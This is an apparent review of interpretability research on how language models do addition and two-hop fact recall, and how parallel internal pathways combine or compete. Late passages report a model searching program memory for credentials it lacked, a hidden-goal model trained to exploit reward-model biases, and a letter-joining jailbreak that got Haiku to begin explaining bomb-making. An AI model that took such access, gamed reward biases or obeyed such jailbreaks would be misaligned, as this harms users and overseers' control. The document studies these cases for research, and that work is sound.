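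$$\text{helix}(a) = C\,B(a)^T, \qquad B(a) = \left[a,\ \cos\tfrac{2\pi a}{T_1},\ \sin\tfrac{2\pi a}{T_1},\ \dots,\ \cos\tfrac{2\pi a}{T_k},\ \sin\tfrac{2\pi a}{T_k}\right]$$

The $T$ values are the periods, and $C$ is a fitted matrix that places the curve in the residual stream. With four periods, nine quantities describe each number.

To test whether the model uses this structure, the researchers gave it a sum with the wrong first number and replaced the residual stream at that number with the fitted helix for the right one. At the best layer, this raised the logit of the right answer by 7.21 on average. Copying the model's real activations raised it by 8.34, and a general-purpose summary with nine dimensions raised it by 6.13. The helix therefore captures most of what GPT-J uses from the first number. The general-purpose summary did better than the helix on some other tasks, including integer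 division, multiplication by 1.5 and a simple equation, so GPT-J probably represents more about numbers than the circles and the line.

Kantamneni and Tegmark propose that the model adds by rotation, which they call the "Clock" algorithm after earlier work on small transformers. In GPT-J it has four steps:

1. The model represents each operand as a helix at its own token.
2. Attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, move both helices to the last token.
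3. MLP layers 14 to 18 combine them into a helix for the sum.
4. MLP layers 19 to 27 use that helix to raise the logits of the answer.

The researchers also fitted periodic functions to the inputs of GPT-J's 4,587 most important neurons, about 1% of the total. When they replaced the real inputs with the fitted ones, the model kept about 75% of the performance it had with the real inputs, so the fitted functions leave about a quarter of that performance unexplained.

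A more serious gap is in step 3, because Kantamneni and Tegmark could not find out how the MLP layers perform the rotation. They suspect that the layers use identities such as

$$\cos(a+b) = \cos a \cos b - \sin a \sin b$$

but could not isolate this computation in the model. The helix for the sum also had a weaker causal effect in Llama 3.1 8B than in the other two models, and the researchers think it likely that Llama uses a modified method.

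### The sum 36 + 59 on four circles

On a circle with period $T$, the number $n$ sits at an angle of $360° \times n/T$. Adding two numbers means adding their angles and dropping any full turns.

| Period | Angle of 36 | Angle of 59 | Angle of the sum | What it implies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0° | 180° | 180° | the sum is odd |
| 5 | 72° | 288° | 0° | it is divisible by 5 |
| 10 | 216° | 324° | 180° | it ends in 5 |
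| 100 | 129.6° | 212.4° | 342° | it ends in 95 |

In exact arithmetic, the circle with period 100 would almost be enough by itself. But neighbouring numbers are only 3.6° apart on it, so a small error would turn 95 into 94 or 96. The circle with period 2 puts both 94 and 96 on the opposite side from 95.

A simplified way to read out the answer is to give each candidate $n$ a score that is highest when its angles match those of the sum:

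$$S(n) = \sum_{T \in \{2,5,10,100\}} \cos\frac{2\pi(n-95)}{T}$$

The score is 4 for 95, but only 1.12 for 94 and 96. The numbers 85 and 105 get 3.81, because they match 95 on three of the four circles and nearly match it on the last. In this scheme, therefore, errors of ten should be common. (195 ties with 95 on every circle, so the straight part of the helix or a longer period has to rule it out.)

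GPT-J makes errors of this kind. Of its wrong numerical answers, 45.7% were too low by ten and 27.9% were too high by ten. Kantamneni and Tegmark attribute these errors to the last step, since GPT-J's logits rise and fall with a period of ten and tilt slightly toward smaller numbers. A failure to carry could also explain the low answers, but they found that the errors were not significantly more common when the last digits added up to more than ten.

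Separate routes for size and last digit, like Haiku's, would produce the same errors. The errors are therefore good evidence for partial answers computed in parallel, but they can't show whether the parts are circles.

### Goodfire's addition module

In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) looked for the rotation step in Llama 3.1 8B, beginning with questions such as "What month is six months after August?". Llama treats August as 8, adds 6 to get 14, and converts 14 to February, using the same neurons that it uses for ordinary sums. It represents months on a circle of twelve, but it does not answer by moving six steps round that circle.

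To isolate this module, the researchers first used a training procedure to search for a small subspace of the residual stream that holds one piece of information, such as the month in the question. They tested the subspace by copying only that part from one prompt into another. If it holds the month, copying it from "six months after October" into "two months after April" should make the model answer December. Just before the MLP in layer 18, such swaps worked more than 95% of the time for the month and the number of months. Just after it, swapping the month worked far less often, but swapping the answer now worked. This MLP was therefore where the model combined the two inputs.

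Next they looked for neurons in layer 18 whose output vectors lay largely within the answer subspace for ordinary addition. They found 28, about 0.2% of the layer. Setting these neurons to zero reduced accuracy on sums from 95% to 24%. When they kept these neurons and removed all others in the layer, accuracy was still 86%. Most of the remaining loss was on sums of two large numbers, so the selection may have missed some neurons with long periods.

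The 28 neurons fall into groups with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 or 100. Each group writes to the circle with its own period, and the outputs of its neurons add up to an arrow that points to the sum on that circle. For 18 + 4, for example, the arrows point to 0 on the circle with period 2 and to 2 on those with periods 5, 10 and 20. Two neurons handle whether the sum is odd or even, and removing just these two shifted probability from the right answer to its neighbours.

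Two further experiments tested the claim that months and numbers share the module:

- **Swapping sums between tasks.** When the researchers copied the answer subspace from "6+8=" into a question about months, Llama tended to answer February. In the other direction, a question about months made it complete an unrelated sum with the predicted number more than 60% of the time. (This figure includes cases where the result was too large by exactly 100, such as 114 for 14.)
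- **Moving the sum on the circles.** The researchers set the circles to a different sum and the answer changed to match. Moving the sum for "four months after March" from 7 to 6, for instance, should change the answer from July to June. But they had to make the circles ten times their natural size.

The second result is weaker because of that exaggeration. Goodfire's own summary, *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network*, calls the story "compelling, but incomplete" for this reason. The ablations do not have this problem, but they show only that the neurons matter, not that the circles do. The best evidence for the circles is that neurons with a given period write to the circle with the same period.

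Llama's gated MLPs may also explain how a model could multiply the cosines and sines in the identity above. Each neuron computes two values from the residual stream, passes one through a smooth nonlinear function, and multiplies the two. In the questions about months, days and hours, each value depended mainly on a different input in about 17 of the 28 neurons. In ordinary sums, however, both values depended on both operands in every neuron, so the multiplication is harder to follow there.

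The study also shows why finding a shape inside a model is not enough to identify a computation. The model represents the twelve months as a circle at the word "August", but it does not use that circle to add.

### Whether transcoders shatter the circles

Haiku's attribution graph contains a table of digit pairs, whereas the graph of a model that adds using circular representations of numbers should perhaps contain something like a rotation. In a joint review by researchers from Anthropic, Decode, EleutherAI, Goodfire and Google DeepMind, Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues warn that transcoders can "shatter" geometric structure in this way. Training rewards a transcoder for preserving the information in an MLP's output, but not how one number's representation relates to the next.

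The sparsity penalty makes this likely. To describe a position on the circle with period 10, a transcoder could use the circle's two coordinates. Feature activations can't be negative, so this would take four features, two for each coordinate, and usually two would be active. It could also use ten features, one for each last digit, with only one active at a time. The penalty favors the second option because fewer features are active. That option gives the right digit each time but doesn't show that 5 lies between 4 and 6. For pairs of digits, the same penalty favors replacing the rule of adding the angles with a table of a hundred entries.

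The joint review mentions a similar case in GPT-2. Given "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17", the model has to continue with a number above 11. One transcoder feature was active only for years ending in numbers close to 11, and it promoted larger numbers and suppressed smaller ones. An earlier study without transcoders had found a more general mechanism. According to the review, such features are probably narrow because of the way sparse transcoders represent computation.

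The number of inputs compared can't fully explain why some researchers found circles while Ameisen and colleagues described a table. The first group compared hundreds of numbers. A graph covers only one prompt, but Ameisen and colleagues also compared many sums.

Ameisen and colleagues see their features as high-precision and low-precision versions of the Clock method, but note that some important features are not periodic. One responds to numbers that start with 95, and another to numbers that start with 9 (9, 90 to 99, 900 to 999 and so on), a pattern that no fixed period produces. They concede that their features may not be the simplest way to divide up the computation, and that some less important, roughly periodic features may be artifacts of circles in the model.

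The reply shows that circles don't fully explain how Haiku adds, but it doesn't show that Haiku's own neurons contain a table of digit pairs. The argument for a lookup step, the parallelogram constraint, relies on units that sum their inputs and then apply a threshold. Ameisen and colleagues say that the models they studied work this way, as does the transcoder, but gated neurons like Llama's do not. Suppose a gated neuron multiplies two readings, one positive when the first operand is odd and negative when it is even, and the other doing the same for the second operand. The product is then positive exactly when the sum is even, a pattern that the constraint rules out for a single transcoder feature. A transcoder trained on a gated model might therefore need lookup-table features even where the model does not.

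### A test on the same neurons

In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) examined 13 open transcoders for Gemma, Qwen and Llama models and found many features that closely copied a single neuron, with nearly the same input and output directions. In late layers, these "neuron features" accounted for about half of all feature activity.

Shabalin and Piotrowski then looked for Goodfire's 28 addition neurons in three open transcoders. The features that matched those neurons were the only ones with a strong causal effect on addition. Ablating them reduced accuracy from 94.3% to 30.6%, nearly as large a drop as Goodfire got by removing the neurons themselves. The transcoders also contained a group of features that matched the neurons less well and had weaker effects, and they consider this group an artifact of training.

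In these transcoders, the part that matters most for addition remained recognizable, because its features correspond to neurons that Feucht and colleagues had already grouped by period. The match may be only partial, since in one layer of Gemma 3 4B a typical neuron feature was active only about a third as often as its neuron.

The other features are more doubtful. When Shabalin and Piotrowski retrained transcoders from different random starting points, mainly the neuron features reappeared. If some of Haiku's lookup-table features do not correspond to neurons, a second training run might have produced a different table. Nobody outside Anthropic can check this, because neither Haiku nor its transcoder is public.

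### Common ground and remaining differences

All these methods find that models compute several partial answers in parallel and combine them late in the model. The division into size and last digit also appears without transcoders. *Close enough?* (2026) reports that, in earlier work on a fine-tuned GPT-2-XL, components with long periods approximated the size of the answer, while components with short periods did modular arithmetic, which a last digit requires. Transcoders are therefore unlikely to have created the parallel routes in Haiku. The number of routes is less certain, because each method divides the computation differently, into two or three paths, four or six periods, or dozens of heuristics.

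The accounts differ on what the parts are. A table of digit pairs needs an entry for each pair, while a rotation is one operation that covers them all. *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) gives a third account, with separate groups of neurons for the ones, tens and hundreds digits. In Llama 3 8B, almost two-thirds of the neurons in the relevant layers were specific to one digit position during addition. A group that produces only the tens digit has to account for the carry, which Haiku's size estimate does not have to do.

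Some of these descriptions are compatible. A neuron with a period of 10 is also a heuristic about last digits, and Nikankin and colleagues accept that models use periodic features but consider them only part of the mechanism. It is still unknown whether one principle organizes most of the heuristics, but the 28 neurons are some evidence that this is true in one important layer of Llama 3.1 8B.

Longer sums do seem to involve a carry, though not the whole-number carry that children learn. Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Addition*, studied Qwen3-4B as it added three ten-digit numbers and wrote the result digit by digit, starting from the left. For each digit, they argue, the model combines the sum of that column, $r_p$, with a continuous estimate of what the columns to its right will contribute:

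$$\Phi_p = \sum_{j \ge 1} \frac{r_{p+j}}{10^j}$$

In 123 + 392 + 136, the hundreds column adds up to 5. The columns to its right add up to 14 and 11, so $\Phi = 1.4 + 0.11 = 1.51$. Rounding down gives a carry of 1, so the hundreds digit of the answer, 651, is 6. When $\Phi$ is close to a whole number, a little noise can push the model's estimate across that number and make the digit wrong by one, which is a common error in such sums. The calculation again combines an exact digit with a graded quantity. But most of the evidence comes from the geometry of the final layer, so we learn less from it about how the model computes the estimate.

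Different models may also add in different ways. According to *Convergent Evolution* (2026), whether circles emerge in models trained from scratch on addition depends on the tokenizer, which cuts text into tokens. If the answer takes several tokens, the model has to compute each one as a sum modulo 1000, and circular representations develop. If the whole answer fits in one token, several strategies work, and the representations vary with the optimizer, the algorithm that adjusts the weights in training. Even conclusive evidence of circles in Llama would therefore not prove that Haiku uses them.

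## Recalling a fact in two steps and by a direct route at once

In Haiku's addition graph, one route provides the answer's rough size and another its last digit, so the model needs both. When Haiku recalls a fact, two routes can instead support the same complete answer. Given the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", Haiku answers "Austin". Its attribution graph contains one route from Dallas through Texas to Austin and another directly from Dallas to Austin.

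Researchers call a question such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" a two-hop question. The first hop goes from Dallas to Texas, the bridge entity, and the second goes from Texas to its capital, Austin. A model could also skip the bridge if it had learned from its training text to associate "Dallas" and "capital" directly with "Austin". Lindsey and colleagues conclude that Haiku uses both routes at once.

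### The paths in the graph

Features for "Dallas", with some help from features for "state", activate a group of features related to Texas. In parallel, features for the word "capital" activate a "say a capital" group, which promotes the names of capital cities. Both groups then raise the logit of "Austin", directly and by activating "say Austin" features. A shortcut edge also connects the Dallas features directly to the "say Austin" features.

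The edge could mean that the model memorized an answer to this kind of question, or just that it learned to associate two cities that many texts mention together. Cross-layer transcoders also tend to merge several steps into one, so a direct edge in the graph may stand for more than one step in the model.

The group labels also leave out some detail. One of the Texas features is active on text about law and government in Texas, although law is irrelevant to this question. Another feature, in a late layer, is active just before the model outputs "Austin" but lowers the logit of that word. Lindsey and colleagues suspect such features regulate the model's confidence, but are unsure of their exact role.

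### The coherent feedforward loop

In a coherent feedforward loop, a source affects a target both directly and through an intermediate, and the two effects have the same sign. Here Dallas is the source, Texas is the intermediate and "say Austin" is the target. The term comes from the biologist Uri Alon's classification of recurring patterns in biological networks.

With one feature for each of the three, the edge formula gives the loop's total effect. Let $a_D$ be the activation of the Dallas feature and $w$ the virtual weights. As long as the Texas feature stays above its threshold, the part of the target's pre-activation that depends on Dallas is

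$$a_D \left( w_{D \to A} + w_{D \to T}\, w_{T \to A} \right)$$

The first term is the direct route and the second is the route through Texas. In Haiku both are positive, so they reinforce each other. If one were negative, the loop would be incoherent and the routes would partly cancel each other.

The graph contains smaller loops of the same kind. Texas features, for example, affect the output both directly and through "say Austin".

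### Suppressing and swapping features

To test the graph, Lindsey and colleagues inhibited each group of features in Haiku by setting their activations to negative multiples of the original values. Inhibiting the Dallas features weakened the Texas and "say Austin" features but left "say a capital" largely unaffected, and Haiku named other state capitals. Inhibiting the "capital" features weakened "say a capital" and "say Austin" but hardly changed the Texas features. When the researchers inhibited "say a capital", Haiku completed the sentence with something other than a capital.

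The model therefore computes the type of answer (a capital) separately from the place. But inhibiting the Dallas features can't distinguish the two-step route from the direct one, because both start with those features.

For a more specific test, the researchers replaced the bridge. They ran the same prompt with Oakland in place of Dallas and found a matching graph with features for California and "say Sacramento". Then they returned to the Dallas prompt, inhibited the Texas features and activated the California ones. Haiku answered "Sacramento". Four more swaps also gave the expected capital:

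| City in the other prompt | Features that replaced Texas | Answer to the Dallas prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Oakland | California | Sacramento |
| Savannah | Georgia | Atlanta |
| Vancouver | British Columbia | Victoria |
| Shanghai | China | Beijing |
| Thessaloniki | Byzantine Empire | Constantinople |

Some of the swaps that did not involve a US state needed a stronger injection. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that these features fit less naturally into a computation that the prompt has set up for states. Even so, the range of answers is good evidence that the second hop is a general step. Memorization of the Dallas question alone would not explain why injecting Byzantine Empire features produces Constantinople.

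### Why the swap does not measure the shortcut

The swaps show that the bridge features can determine the answer, but not how much of the support for "Austin" normally comes through Texas and how much directly from Dallas.

In an invented example, the direct route adds 3 to the logit for "Austin" and the Texas features add 1. Multiplying the Texas features by −4 changes their contribution to −4, so the total falls from 4 to −1. A modest push from the California features is then enough to make "Sacramento" the top answer, even though the direct route had supplied three quarters of the support for "Austin". If the direct route had added 1 and the Texas features 3, the total would fall to 1 − 12 = −11, and "Sacramento" would again be the top answer. Because the answer changes in both cases, the change doesn't show which case is the real one.

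Setting the Texas features to zero would be more informative. In this example, "Austin" would lose 1 point in the first case and 3 in the second. But what remained would only give an upper limit for the direct route, because it could also include the effect of information about Texas in error nodes or in features that the researchers did not group under Texas.

### The same question in Gemma and Llama

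Hanna and colleagues repeated the swap in Gemma-2-2B, a much weaker open model, using a cross-layer transcoder with 2.5 million features. They multiplied the Texas features by −4 and set the California features to ten times their value on the Oakland prompt, in layers 16 to 21. The probabilities of the top five tokens changed as follows:

| Before | Probability | After | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
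| Austin | 0.441 | Sacramento | 0.303 |
| not | 0.077 | San | 0.112 |
| the | 0.053 | Austin | 0.087 |
| Texas | 0.041 | not | 0.077 |
| Fort | 0.036 | the | 0.041 |

(Their text gives the same prompt as for Haiku, while the chart of these results gives "Fact: The state containing Dallas has its capital in".)

The second token after the swap, "San", is probably the start of San Francisco or another Californian city. This suggests that the California features promote Californian places in general and the "capital" features help select Sacramento among them.

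After the swap, "Austin" still had a probability of 8.7%. It had been nearly six times as likely as "not" and was now only slightly more likely. A direct route from Dallas could explain the remaining probability, but so could the "capital" features, which promote every capital somewhat. The graph is better evidence for a shortcut in Gemma. Lindsey and colleagues report in their joint review with other laboratories that it contains direct paths from Dallas to Austin as well as the path through Texas.

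Both of these studies depend on transcoders. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) traced the same question through the ordinary MLP neurons of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. They froze the attention patterns and the other nonlinear parts of the model, much as Ameisen and colleagues did, but used no transcoder, so they had no reconstruction error. They kept the 257 neurons that contributed most to the most likely answers, then picked 23 of these with particularly meaningful descriptions.

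The 23 neurons fell into the same six groups found earlier in Haiku: "capital", "state", "Dallas", "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin". When the researchers scaled each group up or down, every group except "state" changed the model's top answer. Suppressing the Texas neurons, for instance, made Llama name capitals of other states.

The 23 neurons were chosen by hand with Haiku's groups already known, so the neat match is less surprising. Some labels are also imprecise. One of the two "Dallas" neurons responds mainly to Houston, and the other to various places in Texas, which makes the first hop harder to distinguish from its result. The interventions are better evidence. On a set of 50 questions about state capitals, changing one "say a capital" neuron usually made Llama answer with the state instead of its capital. The separate steps in Haiku's graph are therefore unlikely to be a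 product of the transcoder.

### Separating real two-step recall from shortcuts

Researchers disagreed about latent two-hop recall, meaning recall without writing down the intermediate step, well before attribution graphs. A correct answer is weak evidence for it because a shortcut gives the same answer. Yang, Kassner and colleagues addressed this problem in *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?* by excluding questions whose first entity and answer might have appeared together in training. The Dallas question would probably not pass this filter because many texts mention both cities.

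Shortcuts account for much of models' apparent success at multi-step reasoning. *Opening the Black Box* (2026), a survey of research on such reasoning, reports that performance drops by nearly a factor of three when researchers remove direct shortcuts. It also reports that attempts to edit a model's knowledge often fail because "shortcut neurons" link the first entity directly to the last. If someone edited a model to place Dallas in another state, such a shortcut could still produce "Austin".

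A stricter method is to teach the model invented facts, which it can't have seen combined. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) did this with models including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o. The models failed to combine two invented facts but could succeed when one fact was invented and the other was real. These results show that models can recall in two steps without a shortcut, but that knowing both facts is not enough for them to do so.

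### Looking for the bridge inside the model

Another approach is to check whether the bridge entity appears during processing. Khandelwal and Pavlick (2025), in *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?*, did this with the logit lens, which converts the residual stream at a middle layer into token scores as if it were the last layer. They tested mainly Llama 3 3B on a range of two-step tasks, using only examples where the model could do each step separately.

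The results varied sharply between tasks. When the model had to find a word's antonym and translate it into Spanish, the English antonym appeared in the middle layers before the Spanish answer. When it had to give the birth year of a film's director, the director never appeared at any layer. The researchers scored each example by the reciprocal of the bridge's best rank among all tokens at any layer, so first place scored 1 and second place 0.5. In 82% of examples, the score was either at least 0.5 or below 0.1. The bridge's visibility was only weakly related to accuracy ($r^2 = 0.22$ across tasks), so the model seems able to use either mechanism well.

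The bridge's visibility depended more on how the model represents words. For some tasks, adding roughly the same vector to any input's embedding gives the output vector for its answer. The better this shift fitted a task, the less visible the bridge was ($r^2 = 0.65$). If a shift can take the model from film to year, representing the director may be unnecessary.

These results seem to describe a choice between two mechanisms, whereas Haiku's graph contains both on one prompt. But the logit lens test records only whether the bridge appears, so it would classify Haiku's answer as two-step and miss the direct edge.

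The opposite error is also possible, because the logit lens can miss a bridge that is present in a form it can't read. *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them* (2026) tested this on 1,302 facts that Qwen2.5-7B answers correctly. The logit lens placed the fact's object among the top ten tokens in 78% of cases where the text stated it, but in at most 0.1% at the bridge. Khandelwal and Pavlick got similar results with a second decoding method and with interventions, so their finding doesn't rest on the logit lens alone. Still, failing to detect the director is weaker evidence for a direct route than detecting the antonym is for a two-step route.

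If a model strictly followed the chain, information about the answer should become available only after the bridge. *Layer-Order Inversion* (2026) reports that knowledge from later hops can already be available at the last token in shallow layers. It proposes that the accumulated context, as well as the chain, prompts recall. This early signal can affect the final answer, especially in weaker models and on questions with more hops. It resembles the direct edges from Dallas to Austin, although the method can't show whether the same kind of connection is responsible.

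### Why the second hop often fails

The two-step route works for Dallas, but models often fail to combine facts they can recall separately. Khandelwal and Pavlick found that when Llama 3 models could recall both facts, the failure rate fell from 72% in the smallest model to 39% in the largest. It did not improve between 70 and 405 billion parameters.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) offer a mechanism in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*. They trained an eight-layer transformer from scratch on invented facts. The training data presented every fact on its own and also combined some of them into two-hop questions. After long training, the model perfectly answered new combinations of the facts used in those questions. It later improved on questions where only the first fact had never been part of a two-hop question in training. But when the second fact had appeared only on its own, accuracy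 stayed near chance.

The first half of the network finds the bridge, which is clearly readable by layer 5, so the second lookup has to happen in the upper layers. When a question needs only a single fact, the lower layers find the answer and the upper layers only have to convert it into an output. The upper layers therefore learn to look up the second fact only if training includes two-hop questions that use it. When Zhang and colleagues made the upper and lower halves share their weights and ran the network twice, both lookups could use the same stored facts, and the model succeeded on all types of question.

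The bridge also has to be in a form that the second lookup can use. Zhang and colleagues' model became able to answer new combinations as its representations of the same entity became interchangeable between facts. They tested this interchangeability by copying an entity's hidden state from one fact into a question that reached the entity through another. *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them* found a similar condition in pretrained models edited to hold new facts. With three editing methods, models answered 36–45% of the two-hop questions in which the bridge's hidden state mostly resembled the new entity, and 14–24% of the rest.

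*Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure* (June 2026) found the same weakness with 100,000 individuals. Models mostly failed to give the birthday of a person's friend if that person had been held out of the two-hop training, even when they could separately name the friend and give the friend's birthday. The Dallas question is a favorable case because texts often discuss Texas and its capital, so Haiku was probably trained on the second hop many times.

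Two-hop questions can be difficult even when the model does not have to recall anything. In *Physics of Language Models* (2026), the prompt stated three people's birth years and, for each person, named another born in the same year. Models with 8 billion parameters, trained on a trillion tokens, could not reliably beat guessing when asked for the birth year of one of these other people. This task depends on moving information between positions in the prompt, so models probably fail at it for a different reason than they fail at recall questions.

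### Measuring two routes separately

*Tracing How Language Models Integrate Temporal Anchors into Factual Recall* (2026) comes closer to the measurement that the Dallas swap lacks. It studies facts that change over time, using prompts that contain a subject and a time cue (the anchor). The anchor can influence the answer directly at the last token, or it can change how the model represents the subject, which then affects the answer. As in the Dallas question, one route is direct and the other passes through an intermediate, although the steps are not the same two hops.

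The researchers tested whether weakening one route strengthens the other. In a Llama, a Qwen, a Ministral and a DeepSeek model, they replaced the subject's internal states with the ones it would have if no position could read the anchor. They then measured how much of the direct route's effect passed through the MLP layers at the last token. This measure rose by 0.17 to 0.30, but the rise is not evidence of compensation, because the measure rose about as much in a control where they did not add the anchor's information back. When they subtracted the control, the change was between −0.045 and 0.010, and the 95% interval included zero in every model.

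The effects of the two routes therefore seem to add up, with neither route compensating for the other. The routes also tend to help on the same questions. Both raised the answer 4 to 9 percentage points more often than they would if they worked independently. If their effects also add up for Dallas and Austin, switching off the Texas features would not strengthen the shortcut, and the drop in the logit of "Austin" would be a fair estimate of what those features contribute.

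## How often several pathways appear, and how they combine or compete

Lindsey and colleagues write that parallel mechanisms, like those for addition and the Dallas question, are "the rule, not the exception" in Haiku. They found several attribution pathways in almost every prompt they investigated, but they give no count, and the prompts they describe are not a random sample.

### What the claim rests on

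Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from their graphs on about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They chose their published cases from these successes and call them a biased sample. The bias could make parallel pathways look either more or less common than they are. Graphs with two or three clean routes are easy to explain, so they may be overrepresented, but a prompt with dozens of tangled routes would probably count as a failure and be left out. Even the mechanisms they explain well are not always present. For example, features for a planned rhyme word appeared in only about half of the poems they investigated.

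How often several pathways appear also depends on what counts as a separate pathway. In a weak sense, nearly every graph has several, because features often affect a target both directly and through other features. Some routes are also what Lindsey and colleagues call "boring". In addition problems, for example, many features are active simply because the prompt is about numbers, or make any number a more likely answer. The stronger claim, that the routes perform different computations, needs evidence from each case.

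Transcoders may also inflate the number of pathways. In their joint review with other laboratories, Lindsey and colleagues describe graphs of models finding a rhyme for "bent". Besides features for words ending in "-ent", the graphs contain features for words ending in "-nt", "-en" and even "-es". It isn't clear whether the model combines these imperfect heuristics or the transcoder has split one mechanism into several features.

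Counting how often several pathways appear would require a definition and a large set of graphs. Patel and colleagues wrote a definition for a language model that scores graphs from 1 to 10 on several qualities, including parallel or competing computation. Near-synonyms of one answer don't count, and a high score requires clearly distinct pathways. However, two routes to the same answer are scored like two routes to rival answers, so the score doesn't distinguish cooperation from competition. Users had already generated more than 7,000 graphs on Neuronpedia by the time of the joint review, though for small models.

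Parallel pathways also appear without transcoders. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) divides a model's weights, rather than its activations, into small components. Its graph for the word "her" in "The princess lost her crown" has two pathways. One carries the information that the princess is female to the next token. The other detects the verb "lost" and signals that a pronoun might follow. Six components were enough to give "her" a high probability, and the same six worked for "The lady lost her crown". But they did not suppress other pathways that would have predicted different words, so a graph with only these two pathways leaves out part of what the model does.

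### Routes that support the same answer

Given "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of", 18L assigns "basketball" a probability of 65%. Ameisen and colleagues found two main paths in the graph. One starts from the words "plays" and "sport" and passes through "say a sport" features, which raise the logits of basketball, football and other sports. The other starts from features for Michael Jordan and other celebrities and passes through basketball features, which raise the logit of "basketball" and lower that of "football". Lindsey and colleagues found the same combination of a general and a specific path in Haiku.

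The two paths can determine the answer together even if neither does so alone. In an invented example, the general path adds 3 to the logit of every sport. The Jordan path adds 3 to the logits of "basketball" and "Chicago" and subtracts 1 from that of "football". The totals are 6 for "basketball", 3 for "Chicago" and 2 for "football". The model therefore favors the word that fits both the question and the person, even if no single feature responds to both conditions. The "capital" and Texas features combine in a similar way in the Dallas question.

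When Ameisen and colleagues suppressed either the "sport" features or the Michael Jordan features, the logit of "basketball" fell sharply, but the other group of features changed comparatively little. If the two groups had formed a single chain, suppressing the first would have weakened the second as well.

Combining routes only at the output can cause problems. Lindsey and colleagues studied a jailbreak, a prompt designed to get a model to answer a request it would normally refuse. In it, the user asks Haiku to join the first letters of four words, which spell "bomb", and explain how to make one. Separate paths promoted the individual letters, and nothing inside the model represented the whole word before Haiku wrote it, so the features that normally detect a harmful request had nothing to respond to. Haiku also had about a 10% probability of misspelling the word, for example as "BOMBO"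 or "BOMH".

### Routes that compete

After Haiku began answering the jailbreak prompt, some features promoted continuing the sentence and others promoted refusing. Partway through the first sentence, the probability of breaking off to refuse was only about 5%. At the start of the next sentence, "new sentence" features combined with harmful-request features to promote "However", and Haiku refused.

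The researchers then set the "new sentence" features to zero. With the attention patterns frozen, Haiku mostly refused directly, without "However". When the attention patterns could change, it kept complying. An important part of this competition therefore happens through changes in the attention patterns, which the graph doesn't explain.

In another case, a user asked which sport Michael Batkin plays, and Haiku apologized and said it could find no record of him. One path in the graph promotes the names of sports, but a stronger path promotes the apology. The stronger path runs through "can't answer" features, which make refusal the default because they receive input from features active in any conversation between a user and the assistant. Features for unfamiliar names further strengthen the "can't answer" features.

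When the question is about Michael Jordan, features for known people and known answers inhibit the "can't answer" features, and Haiku says "Basketball". Here one path weakens the other before it reaches the output, whereas in the Batkin case both paths reach the output and the stronger one determines the answer.

Experiments mostly supported this account:

- Activating the known-answer features in the Batkin prompt made Haiku name a seemingly random sport, in some cases chess.
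- Inhibiting them in the Jordan prompt sometimes produced words such as "Hypothetical" or "Underspecified".
- Activating the unfamiliar-name features in the Jordan prompt was not enough to cause a refusal.

The interventions also had to be much stronger than the features' normal activations. Lindsey and colleagues take this as a sign that they have found only part of the mechanism.

The same mechanism may explain some hallucinations. When asked to name a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, Haiku gave the title of a famous paper he did not write. Several known-answer features were weakly active, and inhibiting them strongly enough made Haiku refuse to answer. The familiar name had apparently suppressed the default refusal even though Haiku could not name one of his papers.

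Competing routes can also represent different explanations of the same evidence. In one example, researchers described to Haiku a pregnant patient with high blood pressure, abdominal pain and raised liver enzymes, and asked which other symptom to check. Haiku answered visual disturbances, which are a sign of preeclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy. Its graph also contained features for gallbladder and bile duct disorders. When the researchers inhibited the preeclampsia features, Haiku's answer changed to decreased appetite, which fits those disorders. The alternative route could therefore determine the answer when the main one was suppressed.

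### One source with opposite effects

In "assert (4 + 5) * 3 ==", the same features for 4 + 5 promote 9 directly and the correct answer, 27, through later features. The direct route has a negative effect on the logit of 27 minus the logit of 9, and the indirect route has a positive effect, so together they form an incoherent feedforward loop.

The 4 + 5 features contribute to both the right answer and the most likely wrong one, so suppressing them should weaken both. This complicates any test of these features.

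Anthropic used steering, which adds a feature's vector to the residual stream, to observe opposite effects of one feature in Claude Mythos Preview, a much later model. In one coding session, the model had searched a running program's memory for credentials it lacked while a feature for unsafe and risky code was active. Steering against this feature made the model pursue the task by ordinary means. Steering toward it also reduced this behavior, but because the model refused more often. In some other settings, moderate steering toward such a feature increased the unwanted action and stronger steering reduced it.

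Anthropic proposes that the feature represents both the action and a negative judgement of it, so a small increase in activation makes the action more prominent, while a large increase triggers a refusal. This is plausible, but the experiment measured only the combined effect on behavior and did not trace the two routes separately.

### A weak route that changes the answer

Lindsey and colleagues also examined a research model that another team had trained to have a hidden goal. Its training texts described supposed biases of reward models, the systems that score a model's answers during training, and it had learned to give answers that fit those biases. One supposed bias was a preference for chocolate in recipes, and when asked for the best ingredient to put in a soup, the model answered "Chocolate".

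The bias features weakly raised the logit of "chocolate", both directly and through "baking ingredients" features. Most of the support came from features for ordinary cooking contexts, such as herbs, which promoted chocolate without input from the bias features. The model was trained to add chocolate to recipes, and the researchers suggest that this created a hardwired route. Yet when they steered against the bias features, the answer changed to "vegetables".

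These results are compatible. Suppose the hardwired route adds 3 to the logit of "chocolate", the bias route adds 1, and the logit of "vegetables" is 3.5. "Chocolate" then has the higher logit, 4 to 3.5, but removing the bias route lowers it to 3, below "vegetables". A route that supplies a quarter of the answer's logit can therefore be necessary for that answer. But as with the Texas features, negative steering can't show whether the bias route was necessary under normal conditions.

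Training a model directly on a behavior doesn't always create a strong independent route for it. After listing top law schools, the same model urged the user to vote in 56% of samples and to call the emergency services when witnessing a crime in 42%. Its training had included the voting advice but not the crime advice. Inhibiting the bias features reduced these rates to 0% and 6%, respectively. If training had created a route for the voting advice that bypassed these features, that route was too weak to produce the advice alone.

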